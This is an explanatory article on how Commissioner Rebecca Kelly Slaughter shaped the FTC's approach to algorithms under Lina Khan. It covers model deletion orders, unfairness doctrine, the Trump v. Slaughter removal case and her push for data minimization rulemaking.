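# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's influence on the FTC's algorithmic enforcement under Lina Khan

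## Who is Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, and what did she ask the FTC to do about algorithms?

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter is an American lawyer who was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from May 2018 to March 2025. The FTC enforces US consumer protection law and, along with the Department of Justice, antitrust law. Slaughter was acting chair in the first half of 2021, then part of the majority under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency from June 2021 to January 2025. In speeches, dissents and one long paper, Slaughter asked the FTC to make companies delete algorithmic models built on unlawfully obtained data, limit the data companies may collect, and treat algorithmic discrimination as an unfair practice. The Commission under Khan took steps on all three. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to Slaughter, because she had one vote among several, Khan set the agenda, and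 some of the ideas were circulating at the agency before Khan arrived.

### How the FTC works

According to the FTC, the President nominates its five commissioners for seven-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. The President also chooses the chair. Congress created the agency in 1914 and has since given it powers under more than 80 statutes, but most of its AI cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

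Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a company deceives consumers if it makes claims for a product without evidence or breaks its own privacy promises. A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Under the test Congress wrote into the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. For example, if a lender prices loans with a secret score, borrowers who pay more are injured, and they cannot avoid a score they have never seen. The lender would argue that the score lets it lend to people whom banks used to refuse, and the case may depend on whether that benefit outweighs the injury. Section 5 does not mention data, algorithms or discrimination, so its application to them depends heavily on how a majority of commissioners reads it.

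Staff attorneys investigate and recommend a case, and the commissioners vote on whether to bring it. Most companies settle by signing a consent order. The order binds the company, which can face civil penalties for breaking it, but no court rules on whether the FTC's legal theory is right. The FTC can therefore use the same theory in many orders without a judge ever approving it. To bind a whole market, the Commission has to write a rule, usually through the slow procedure in Section 18 of the FTC Act.

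The chair has far more power than the other commissioners. A 1950 reorganization plan put the chair in charge of administering the agency, including hiring and supervising staff and allocating work and money. In practice, the chair also decides what comes to a vote. The other commissioners can only vote, publish dissents or concurrences, and try to persuade others.

A commissioner in the minority can have some influence. In *Keynote Remarks*, delivered to a conference on the agency's future, Slaughter (2026) recalled that career staff had treated all five commissioners as their principals and given them equal access to documents, though she conceded that staff had some incentive to match the chair's views. She also recalled that her fellow Democrat Rohit Chopra had made clear how much he cared about holding individual executives liable. By her account, the Republican chairman, Joseph Simons,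 took up Chopra's idea and authorized staff to pursue individuals in order to win both Democrats' votes.

### From the minority to the chair, and into Khan's majority

Slaughter came to the FTC from the Senate. According to a questionnaire she filed with the Senate Commerce Committee, she worked for Senator Charles Schumer for nine years from 2009, the last four as chief counsel, and her portfolio covered antitrust, consumer protection, privacy and technology. President Trump named her to a Democratic seat, and she took office on 2 May 2018 with Chopra and the Republican Noah Phillips.

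For her first two and a half years, Slaughter was one of two commissioners in the minority, and she made her case mainly through dissents. In July 2019 she and Chopra opposed the $5 billion settlement with Facebook because they thought it would not deter the company. Two months later she voted against a settlement with YouTube over advertising to children. The settlement required people who upload videos to label those made for children, and she wanted it to require YouTube to check the labels, perhaps with software. YouTube later announced that it would use machine learning to look for mislabelled videos. Slaughter noted that this resembled her proposal, but that it was voluntary and the company could stop at any time. Her account does not show that her dissent led to YouTube's decision.

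President Biden designated Slaughter acting chair on 21 January 2021 (Orrick, *Biden names Slaughter acting FTC Chair*, 2021). She controlled the staff and the calendar, but Simons's departure left two Democrats and two Republicans on the commission, so she needed at least one Republican vote to pass anything. Khan took over as chair on 15 June 2021 and gave the Democrats a third vote.

| Period | Democrats–Republicans | Chair | Slaughter's position |
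|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 – January 2021 | 2–3 | Simons | Minority |
| January – June 2021 | 2–2 | Slaughter (acting) | Leads a split Commission |
| June – October 2021 | 3–2 | Khan | Majority |
| October 2021 – May 2022 | 2–2 | Khan | Chair's party, no majority |
| May – October 2022 | 3–2 | Khan | Majority |
| October 2022 – March 2023 | 3–1 | Khan | Majority |
| April 2023 – March 2024 | 3–0 | Khan | Majority |
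| Spring 2024 – January 2025 | 3–2 | Khan | Majority |
| Early 2025, after Khan left | 2–2 | Andrew Ferguson | Opposition |

The seven-month split shown in the middle of the table began when Chopra left to run another agency. It ended when the Senate confirmed Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar, on 11 May 2022, as McCambridge, Muse and Tucker recount in *Bedoya's Confirmation Restores Democratic FTC Majority*. A tied vote fails. According to Bloomberg Tax's *FTC's Khan Gets Path to Go Big on Antitrust With Biden's Nominee*, the impasse kept the agency from suing to block Amazon's purchase of the film studio MGM in March 2022. Anything the Commission adopted on algorithms in those months had to be acceptable to a Republican as well.

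### The 2021 paper

Slaughter published her fullest statement on algorithms in August 2021, two months after she handed the chair to Khan. *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) sorts the harms that algorithms do to consumers into six kinds and examines which of the FTC's legal powers might address them. Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal worked in her office as attorney adviser and paralegal. The views were Slaughter's alone, and the Commission did not endorse them.

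Three of the harms come from flaws in a particular system: bad input data, conclusions the data cannot support, and a failure to test. The other three can come from systems that work as designed. In proxy discrimination, a seemingly innocent variable such as a postcode stands in for race or another protected trait. "Surveillance capitalism", a phrase Slaughter borrowed from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, is the business of collecting personal data on a huge scale to hold people's attention and sell it. The sixth harm is to competition. The paper organizes remedies by statute, so the pairing of harms and tools below is based on its examples.

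| Harm | Example | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty inputs | Amazon's hiring tool, trained on mostly male résumés | Unfairness; accuracy duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Faulty conclusions | Software that scores personality from a 30-second video | Deception |
| Inadequate testing | Hospital software that used past spending to stand for medical need | Unfairness; self-testing by lenders; a Section 18 rule |
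| Proxy discrimination | Facebook's "Lookalike Audiences" for housing adverts | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) for loans; unfairness elsewhere |
| Surveillance capitalism | YouTube recommendations to small children | The children's privacy law COPPA; unfairness for secret collection; compulsory industry studies |
| Harm to competition | Pricing software that helps rivals collude | Antitrust law; compulsory industry studies |

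Amazon's hiring tool shows how faulty inputs can cause unintended harm. The company trained a model on the résumés it had received, most of which came from men. The model treated that skew as a sign of a good candidate and so put women at a disadvantage. Engineers tried to correct it, but the model kept reproducing the pattern, and Amazon abandoned the project before deploying it.

If another employer used such a model, employment discrimination law would apply first, and the FTC does not enforce it. Slaughter argued that Section 5 offers a second route, since shutting someone out of an opportunity because of a protected trait could itself be unfair. Under the unfairness test, a lost job is a substantial injury, and an applicant cannot avoid a ranking she does not know about. The employer would cite the savings from automated screening as the countervailing benefit. The argument is weaker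 in two places, because the statute protects "consumers", an odd word for job applicants, and the Commission would have to show what an opaque model had done to them. A deception case against a vendor who had sold the tool as a reliable way to find the best candidates would be much easier, because the FTC could ask the vendor for proof. Slaughter called deception "well-trodden ground" for the agency.

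Slaughter had better evidence for her case for testing. The hospital software was meant to pick out patients who needed extra care, and it predicted need from past spending. White patients spend more on health care than equally sick Black patients, so the software favoured them. Researchers estimated that the error cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. The manufacturer then worked with them and reduced the bias by 84 percent. Comparing the results by race was enough to reveal the flaw, and Slaughter and her colleagues thought such a check might have caught it years earlier.

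Lenders have a particular reason not to check whether they discriminate. Outside mortgage lending, the regulation under ECOA generally forbids them to ask borrowers about race or sex, in the hope that a lender who does not know will not discriminate. Lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance, but hardly any do, perhaps because they fear the data would be used as evidence against them. Slaughter wanted enforcers to treat self-testing, and changes made in response to it, as a sign of good faith, and the absence of testing as a sign of indifference. This is among the most practical ideas in the paper, and it required no new law.

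She also praised a remedy she called "algorithmic disgorgement", or model deletion, which is an order to destroy models or algorithms developed with unlawfully obtained data. Her example was the FTC's January 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum.

### The limits she admitted

Slaughter described unfairness as "an imperfect tool" for addressing discrimination. The test's requirements on avoidable injury and countervailing benefits add hurdles to cases in which the injury is already hard to pin down. A mortgage study she cited found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on home purchase loans from face-to-face lenders, and 5.3 more from online lenders that used algorithms. The algorithms discriminated, but less than the loan officers they replaced. A lender could argue that this improvement outweighs the injury, and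 Slaughter's paper does not fully answer that argument. She held that proxy discrimination with a disparate impact should bring liability regardless of intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. ECOA cases had long used that standard, but it was not established under Section 5.

Rulemaking also has limits. Section 18 requires an advance notice, reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, special notifications to Congress and informal hearings on disputed facts, none of which an ordinary agency rule needs. Slaughter thought a rule on algorithms could require transparency, fairness and accountability, and that even starting one would improve the public debate. But she acknowledged that the FTC can ban by rule only what it could already challenge case by case under the Act. A rule would tell companies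 in advance what is prohibited, but it could not make discrimination an unfair practice if the courts rejected that theory.

She also didn't think the agency was equipped for the work. She asked for more money and more technologists, and she supported bills in Congress that would make companies assess their automated systems for bias and would write civil rights protections into a federal privacy law. Congress has passed neither measure. That left the Commission with the powers it had in 2021, when it had just lost one of its most useful ones.

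### AMG Capital and the loss of money remedies

On 22 April 2021, while Slaughter was acting chair, the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to go straight to federal court for an injunction, and for decades the agency had also used it to ask judges to make defendants give money back. In this case, the lower courts had ordered a payday lending business to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that the power to seek an injunction does not include the power to seek restitution or the surrender of profits.

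The FTC still has other, narrower ways to obtain money. It can recover losses from a company that breaks one of its rules, or after a full administrative case if it then persuades a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can seek civil penalties mainly against those who violate a rule, an existing order or certain statutes. A company that trains a model on improperly obtained data may therefore owe nothing if it breaks no specific rule and has no earlier order against it.

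The *AMG Capital* decision made non-monetary remedies such as model deletion more valuable. Slaughter and colleagues traced the authority for model deletion to the Commission's general power to order relief reasonably tailored to the violation, which the decision did not affect. The decision also strengthened the case for rulemaking under Section 18, because violating a rule does bring penalties. Neither idea originated with the decision, since the Everalbum settlement came three months earlier and Slaughter had been describing "data abuses" as broader than privacy since 2019.

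### Removal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Slaughter's influence inside the FTC ended on 18 March 2025, when President Trump fired her and Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Court had upheld that limit for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Both commissioners sued. Bedoya resigned in June, citing three months without income.

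A district judge ruled for Slaughter on 17 July 2025, and she was back at headquarters the next day, according to EPIC's *FTC Commissioner Slaughter Reinstated by Court* (2025). Her return did not last, and the litigation continued. An appeals court sided with her on 2 September, but Chief Justice Roberts paused her reinstatement later that month. During her few days back in September, she learned of a new rule barring staff from speaking directly to commissioners other than the chair. Under that rule, the other commissioners can still vote on a case but have lost most of their ways to shape it beforehand.

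On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power, that the President must be able to remove those who exercise it, and that the statutory limit on removing commissioners is unconstitutional. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of unsettling more than a century of law and practice.

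Former officials disagree about how much the lost protection had mattered. At the conference where Slaughter spoke, Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican former acting chair, acknowledged most of the benefits Slaughter described but attributed them to the agency's customs. She thought some of those customs had begun to break down under Biden (American Antitrust Institute, *Rapporteur's Report*, 2026). The new rule about staff partly supports her view, because Slaughter described equal access as a custom that the statute had never guaranteed.

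### What would count as influence

Similarities between Slaughter's speeches and the Commission's later orders are not enough to show that she caused those orders. Evidence that she proposed an idea first would strengthen the case, but ideas at an agency usually have several sources. On discrimination, for example, her own paper cites a 2016 FTC report on big data and an October 2019 comment by Chopra on how neutral-seeming data can substitute for a protected trait.

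She may also have held an office or a vote that the decision needed. As acting chair, she could direct staff. When Democrats held a 3–2 majority, a proposal that both Republicans opposed needed her vote as well as Khan's and Bedoya's. From April 2023 until March 2024, the three Democrats were the only commissioners, so a motion could pass with two votes and hers was not strictly necessary.

The wording of what the Commission adopted is better evidence of her influence. If an order, a rulemaking notice or a statement cites her or uses a distinctive piece of her reasoning, that is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially if the idea was missing from earlier FTC documents.

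The hardest part of crediting Slaughter with a result is ruling out that someone else explains it equally well. Khan, Chopra and Bedoya all had views on data and algorithms, and career staff and Republican-led commissions carried cases from one administration to the next. Model deletion is harder to credit to Slaughter because the FTC ordered a form of it against Cambridge Analytica in December 2019, when she was in the minority.

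## Did the FTC's orders to delete AI models come from her?

Slaughter did not originate model deletion. The FTC ordered it twice under the Republican chairman Joseph Simons, and the main orders under Khan reused language that agency staff had drafted while he was chairman. In 2021, Slaughter gave the remedy its best-known justification and, as acting chair, promised to seek it again. Rohit Chopra had made much the same argument a month earlier, and Khan had once worked for him, so the idea could also have reached her through him.

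### Why the FTC goes after the model

A company could collect a million photographs by lying to the people in them, then use the photographs to train a facial recognition model. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it can tell faces apart, after which the company no longer needs the photographs. If the FTC orders it to delete only the photographs, it can comply and keep selling the model, which now holds most of their value. To take away what the company gained by lying, the order has to cover the model too.

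Courts already treat money this way. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and buys property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, because otherwise the thief would keep a profit. Lawyers call this disgorgement. A company can't usefully hand a model over to the people in the photographs, however, so it destroys the model and nobody receives anything. In *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), the law firm Weil compared this to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which prosecutors can't use evidence that police found through an illegal search.

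A model also retains traces of its training data. Lee imagines a cat detector trained only on orange tabbies. A user who never saw the pictures could guess what they showed from the cats the detector fails to spot. Some models can reproduce individual training items almost exactly. Deletion therefore partly protects the people whose data the company took, although Lee considers this incidental to a remedy meant to deter companies.

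Slaughter and colleagues cited two cases to support the FTC's power to order relief reasonably tailored to the violation. In *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952), the Supreme Court said that an FTC order may go beyond the "narrow lane" of past violations and "close all roads to the prohibited goal". In the second, a 2006 decision, an appeals court allowed orders broader than the unlawful conduct. This supports model deletion only up to a point, because the *Ruberoid* language is about stopping a company from breaking the law again, whereas a model is largely a gain from having already broken it. A company could argue that the FTC was in effect confiscating profit, and a judge might be receptive to that argument after *AMG Capital*. No company made it in the cases Lee describes. All but one settled, and the exception, Cambridge Analytica, had already collapsed and did not contest the order.

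### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

Cambridge Analytica was a political data firm that used a Facebook app to gather information on more than 50 million people, including friends of the app's users. The app told users it would not collect identifiable information, then collected their Facebook IDs. The firm reportedly used the data to build psychological profiles of voters. The FTC filed its complaint in July 2019, more than a year after the firm announced it was closing. The final order, which Lee dates to 25 November 2019 and Slaughter's paper to 6 December, told the firm to delete the data and any work product derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The order could have had little effect on a defunct company, but it gave the agency a precedent.

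Everalbum was still in business. It ran Ever, a free app for storing photos, and sold facial recognition technology under the name Paravision to clients in security and air travel. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but it was on by default. Until April 2019, most users outside Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union had no way to turn it off. The company used their photos to develop the technology it sold. It also broke a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts.

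The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete, within 30 days, the photos and videos of everyone who had asked to deactivate an account. Within 90 days, the company had to delete "face embeddings", strings of numbers derived from an image of a face, unless the user had expressly agreed to their creation. By the same deadline, it had to destroy any "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of the Ever app. It had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

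The definition of Affected Work Product is very broad. Everalbum could keep a face embedding if the user consented, but the order has no such exception for models. The definition also covers any model trained on even one photo from any Ever user, including those in Illinois or Texas who had been given a choice. Everalbum could still build new facial recognition models as long as it told users clearly what it was doing and obtained their express consent.

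LexBlog's *FTC Takes Aim at Facial Recognition Claims in Latest Deception Settlement* (2021) reports that the FTC announced the settlement on 11 January 2021 with the approval of all five commissioners. Three of the five were Republicans. The agreement lists staff attorneys James Trilling and Robin Wetherill as signatories for the agency and has an approval line for Andrew Smith, who ran the consumer protection bureau under Simons. Slaughter's vote was not decisive, and nothing in the agreement suggests that its deletion clause came from her office. The order became final in May 2021, while she was acting chair, but the Commission had already accepted its terms.

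### Chopra's argument and Slaughter's

Chopra (2021) published his view first, in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, dated 8 January. He wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called it "an important course correction". He contrasted it with the 2019 settlements with YouTube and Facebook, in which a 3–2 majority had let the companies keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data. Slaughter had voted against both settlements too, though she objected to the YouTube one mainly over the labelling of videos.

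Her own thinking had been moving in the same direction. In *FTC Data Privacy Enforcement*, a speech she gave three months before the Everalbum settlement, Slaughter (2020) said that remedies should convince both the offender and its competitors that breaking the law is not worth the risk. She wanted the agency's economists to estimate everything a company gains from a violation, including growth and competitive advantage. She listed "disgorgement of data" among the remedies but did not mention models, although the Cambridge Analytica order was almost a year old.

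On 10 February 2021, in one of her first speeches as acting chair, Slaughter told the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that the FTC routinely takes back money from companies that market products deceptively (Slaughter, 2021, *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*). She said the agency could apply the same principle to data, as it had in Everalbum, by making violators give up the algorithms as well as the data. She wanted the agency to seek two kinds of relief, "meaningful disgorgement" and notice to the people affected. She credited the Everalbum remedy to the Commission and did not claim to have devised it.

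It isn't clear who coined the phrase "algorithmic disgorgement". Slaughter talked about disgorging algorithms in the February speech but did not use the phrase. Nine days later, the law firm Orrick used it as a heading in its note on her remarks, *FTC Chairwoman Slaughter Sets Sights on Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (2021), and she used it in her Yale paper that August. She helped to spread it, but she may have picked it up from lawyers who were summarizing her speech.

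After Khan became chair, Slaughter said in an interview for Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, "I anticipate pushing for remedies that really get at the heart of ..." She also said that, for her, deleting the algorithms had been an important part of the Cambridge Analytica outcome. That suggests she valued the remedy in 2019, though she was speaking after it had become prominent.

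Law firms treated her remarks as a forecast. Orrick told clients that algorithmic disgorgement was "here to stay". Wilson Sonsini's *Acting FTC Chairwoman Slaughter Previews Potential FTC Priorities Under New Administration* found the speech a useful guide even though nobody yet knew whom Biden would choose as permanent chair. Kate Berry of Davis Wright Tremaine, quoted in Digiday, expected the FTC to consider formal demands for information about companies' use of AI. These firms had a commercial reason to alert clients to new risks, and they would have written about a speech by any acting chair. Still, Weil also used her words to explain the Everalbum order, and as late as January 2024 Mintz (2024) was quoting her paper on the remedy's purpose and legal basis. Companies deciding how carefully to handle training data were therefore getting her version of the rule from their own lawyers.

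### The orders under Khan

The FTC announced its next model deletion order in 2022, eight months after Khan replaced Slaughter as chair. The table compares the next three orders with the two from Simons's time, based on Lee's account.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Lied about collecting identifiable Facebook data | The data, and algorithms or equations derived from it |
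| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition | Photos from closed accounts, face embeddings made without consent, and models |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | 2022 | Collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent, and kept it too long | Data collected without notice and consent, and models |
| Edmodo, an online education platform | 2023 | Collected and used children's data without notice to parents or their consent | Improperly collected data, and models |
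| Ring, Amazon's home camera company | 2023 | Gave employees and contractors access to private videos while advertising security | Recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018, and models |

Amazon's Alexa case, also from 2023, does not belong in the table. The settlement required Amazon to delete inactive children's accounts and certain voice recordings and geolocation data. Lee does not count it among that year's model deletion orders. Deleting recordings does not remove what a company's models have already learned from them, which model deletion is meant to do.

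The wording of the orders suggests that they came from agency staff. The WW order uses the Everalbum term "Affected Work Product" and defines it in almost the same way, replacing biometric information from Ever users with personal information from children who used Kurbo, a weight-management program. The Edmodo and Ring orders have similar definitions. Agency lawyers seem to have taken a clause that worked in one settlement and adapted it for the next. None of this language comes from Slaughter's speech, which she gave a month after the FTC published the Everalbum agreement.

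The balance of votes also does little to support her claim. The government filed the WW complaint in February 2022, when the Commission was split 2–2, so the case could hardly have gone ahead without some Republican cooperation. The Edmodo and Ring settlements came in May 2023, when all three commissioners were Democrats and two votes could carry a motion. Slaughter may have influenced the WW case because she had controlled the staff for the first half of 2021 and had told them to be creative about remedies. That is plausible, but showing it would require internal records. Khan, who had been Chopra's legal adviser, could just as easily have brought the idea with her.

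The remedy also became more common under Khan. Lee counts at least nine settlements after Cambridge Analytica that included model deletion, three of them in 2024 (Avast, Cerebral and X-Mode). It is easier to give Khan most of the credit for this increase, since she decided which settlements came to a vote.

### Does deletion deter companies?

Slaughter and her colleagues wanted the Everalbum order to show companies that training models on illicit data was "Not worth it." Whether it deters them depends on how likely the FTC is to catch them. Suppose a company can spend $6 million on a model that will earn $10 million. If the FTC can only make it erase the data, the company makes $4 million whether or not it is caught. If the FTC can also destroy the model, and there is a 30 percent chance that it does so before the model earns anything, expected earnings fall to $7 million and expected profit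 to $1 million. The project remains profitable on average unless the chance of deletion reaches 40 percent, and in practice the FTC usually acts after a product has been earning money for some time.

The figures are invented, but they show why deletion works better alongside a fine. Everalbum paid no penalty, which Chopra called "unfortunate". He wanted the FTC to write a rule under Section 18 so it could fine companies for a first offence. The WW and Edmodo orders included civil penalties because the children's privacy law COPPA allows them, and the Ring order included a money judgment.

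Ordering a company to delete a model has a practical advantage over making it pay. The agency doesn't have to work out a fair price for something like the unauthorized use of a face, which there is no good way to do. A company whose main asset is its model is also likely to worry more about losing it than about a fine it can treat as a business expense.

The practical effect of the FTC's orders is harder to judge, because they cover "any" model developed with the data and do not name a particular one. Everalbum clearly had a product to lose, but the orders do not show whether WW or Edmodo had trained anything valuable on children's data. If they had not, they lost very little under the clause.

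### When deletion hits the wrong target

Lee's main criticism is that people now use one name for two remedies. Data-based deletion applies to a model because of how a company made it, as with Everalbum. Use-based deletion applies to a model because of what it does, even if the company obtained all the training data lawfully. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool would have been a good candidate for use-based deletion, since it had one purpose and its bias had proved hard to remove. Slaughter's argument about illegal profits supports only data-based deletion, which takes away a gain from wrongdoing. Use-based deletion resembles the recall of a dangerous product, and regulators normally order a full recall only when a warning or repair wouldn't be enough. In Lee's view, the FTC began to blur the distinction with its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

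Even data-based deletion can be disproportionate. Under the "in whole or in part" language, a small amount of tainted data requires deleting an entire model, which the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls the "no bad bytes rule". Lee considers what would happen if training GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, on Shakespeare turned out to be illegal. The model would be almost as useful without the plays, so destroying it would take far more from OpenAI than the company had gained. But a small share of the data can also provide much of a product's value. Thomson Reuters built a legal assistant by further training GPT-4 on about 30,000 legal questions, a tiny share of the total data but probably the source of most of the product's value to lawyers. If the company had obtained those questions illegally, Lee thinks deletion might be justified. Wilf-Townsend (2024) goes further in *Ordering Model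 Deletion*, arguing that the remedy would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in several realistic situations, including the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI.

The other difficulty is that many companies may depend on the same model. A data broker might break the law and assure a developer that its data is clean. If the FTC then orders deletion, the developer loses its model, while the broker is unaffected because it never owned the model. The developer's customers also suffer. One language model might power both a biased résumé-screening tool and a harmless email summarizer, and destroying it would shut down both.

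These objections are strong against an order to delete a large general-purpose model, but much weaker against the FTC's early cases. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum collected the data themselves, deceived the people it came from, and used it to build their own products. Lee herself calls Cambridge Analytica a prime example of when deletion makes sense. But the FTC kept using Everalbum's broad definition, which has no exception for a model that contains very little tainted data or that thousands of innocent businesses rely on. The Commission could fix this by writing narrower orders. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Lee, 2026), a podcast episode from August, Lee discussed alternatives such as further training to correct a model and "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data without destroying the model.

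### The remedy in 2026

Under Republican leadership, the FTC has become less enthusiastic about ordering deletion. At a privacy conference on 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. He added that "all options are definitely on the table" but that a remedy had to solve the actual problem. That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive data practices. The companies had to stop misrepresenting what they do with data, but did not have to pay or delete anything. A $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney did not require deletion either, although WW and Edmodo had to delete both data and models after the FTC accused them under the same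 law.

Two settlements are weak evidence of a policy, and the facts of the cases may explain the difference. But model deletion exists at the FTC only as a term in individual orders. No rule requires it, and no court has endorsed it in a contested case, so if Meador and his colleagues in the majority dislike the remedy, they can stop asking for it without announcing a change.

Other authorities have also taken up model deletion. Texas asked a court in 2022 to make Meta destroy algorithms trained on Texans' biometric data, but the settlement did not require this. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that national regulators may, in some circumstances, order a company to erase an AI model developed with unlawfully processed personal data. A month later South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which customers were likely to run short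 of money. Alipay had built it with data from about 40 million people who had not properly consented.

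## How far did her case for collecting less data become FTC policy?

Slaughter argued for data minimization, which the FTC required in some of its orders but never in a rule. Data minimization means collecting only the data needed for the service a person asked for, and using it only for that service. She made the case at length in two speeches in October 2021. In August 2022 the Commission opened the rulemaking on data practices that she had wanted since 2019, and from that autumn it wrote versions of minimization into settlements with individual companies. Her influence is easier to show here than with model deletion because her colleagues credited her in writing, but they did so mainly for getting a rulemaking started, and minimization was an old idea with many supporters.

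### Why she wanted companies to collect less

Slaughter (2021), in *Disputing the Dogmas of Surveillance Advertising*, told an advertising industry conference that mass data collection did more than harm privacy. It also fed discrimination, misinformation and the monitoring of workers, and it helped the biggest platforms shut out rivals. She wanted to call all of these "data abuses" because she thought the name would affect the remedy. People who think the problem is companies sharing data without permission will ask for better permission forms, which won't help if the collection itself does the damage.

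Her main example was Brightest Flashlight Free, an app that turned on a phone's camera flash but also recorded users' locations and sent them to advertising networks. The FTC brought a case in 2013 because the developer had not disclosed this. Under that theory, the developer could have kept collecting locations after adding a line to the app's terms of service, and Slaughter doubted that most users would have noticed the line. Minimization would bar the app from collecting locations at all, because a flashlight works without them.

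Slaughter had several reasons for thinking that notice and consent fail. One widely cited estimate is that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 76 working days. A person who did read them could still only accept the terms or go without the service. Many sites also use "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people towards agreeing. And much of the trade in data is between companies the consumer has never dealt with, which leaves the consumer no chance to refuse.

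Three weeks later she gave a revised version to privacy professionals. In *Wait But Why?* (2021), Slaughter noted that FTC staff had just published a study of six internet providers. Providers had combined their own data with data from brokers and sorted customers into segments with labels such as "viewership-gay", "Jewish" and "last income decile". Many promised not to sell personal information, then disclosed in the fine print other ways they could make money from it. Some of her best evidence came from this study, which the Republican-led FTC had begun in 2019 under Simons.

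Slaughter traced data minimization to the Fair Information Practice Principles, a long-standing set of privacy standards, and pointed out that the children's privacy law COPPA and the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) already included it. She cited a May 2021 report by the digital rights group Access Now for her definition. She also knew the concept from the Senate, where she had worked on ending the National Security Agency's bulk collection program. Intelligence agencies must promptly destroy records that contain no relevant intelligence, and she thought companies should face similar limits. She conceded, however, that minimization had not lived up to its promise in national security.

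### What would happen to advertising

Slaughter said that data minimization would not ban surveillance advertising but "would effectively disable it". Advertising networks profile people by combining data from many apps and sites. If each app can collect only what its own service needs, the networks have little to combine, and an app that can't sell location data has no reason to gather it. Advertisers could still choose ads by context, such as running shoes beside an article about marathons. She did not object to services funded by advertising, as radio and newspapers had long been.

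Collecting less data could cost publishers money, but Slaughter cited a 2019 study by Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti, which found that behavioural advertising raised publishers' revenue by only about 4 percent over ads that did not use cookies. She also mentioned that the *New York Times* had stopped behavioural targeting on its European pages without losing advertising revenue, but admitted that the newspaper's fame might make it a special case.

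The 4 percent figure is weaker support than she suggested. Google published an experiment the same year in which it disabled third-party cookies for some users, and revenue at the 500 largest publishers in the test fell by 52 percent on average. Google had an obvious interest in that result, but the two figures are too far apart for either to be conclusive.

Slaughter's better argument was that studies of a market where some users can still be tracked can't show what ads would sell for under a ban on tracking. Suppose advertisers pay $1 to reach a user they can track and 50 cents to reach one they can't. A researcher might conclude that a ban would halve revenue. But under a ban, advertisers could no longer move their budgets to trackable users, so they would compete for untrackable ones, and the 50-cent price might rise. This argument weakens both Google's figure and the 4 percent figure.

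By the second speech she had moved the 4 percent study to a footnote and was relying more on fairness, arguing that some loss of revenue might be acceptable if it ended an abusive system. That is a reasonable policy position but an incomplete legal argument, because benefits also count under the unfairness test. If half of publishers' revenue did disappear and free sites began to charge, a company could use that to challenge the rule.

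### From a 2019 speech to a rulemaking

Slaughter first called for a rule in September 2019, while she was in the minority. "I believe the time has come to consider a Mag-Moss data-protection rule," she said at the University of Colorado, using the common nickname for Section 18 rulemaking, after the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975. Bedoya later quoted that sentence in his statement on the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the notice that opened the rulemaking.

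Most people at the agency thought Section 18 was too slow to be worth using. In the summer of 2019, Kurt Walters, a law clerk in Slaughter's office, began researching whether they were right. His work became an article for the *Harvard Law & Policy Review*, subtitled "A Call to Revive Section 18 Rulemaking at the FTC". Khan and Bedoya both cited it in 2022, and Slaughter singled out his contribution as extraordinary.

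The FTC had made its rulemaking procedure slower than Congress required. In her October 2020 speech on privacy enforcement, Slaughter proposed that the Commission rewrite its Rules of Practice to drop extra, self-imposed comment periods and choose presiding officers well placed to run an efficient process.

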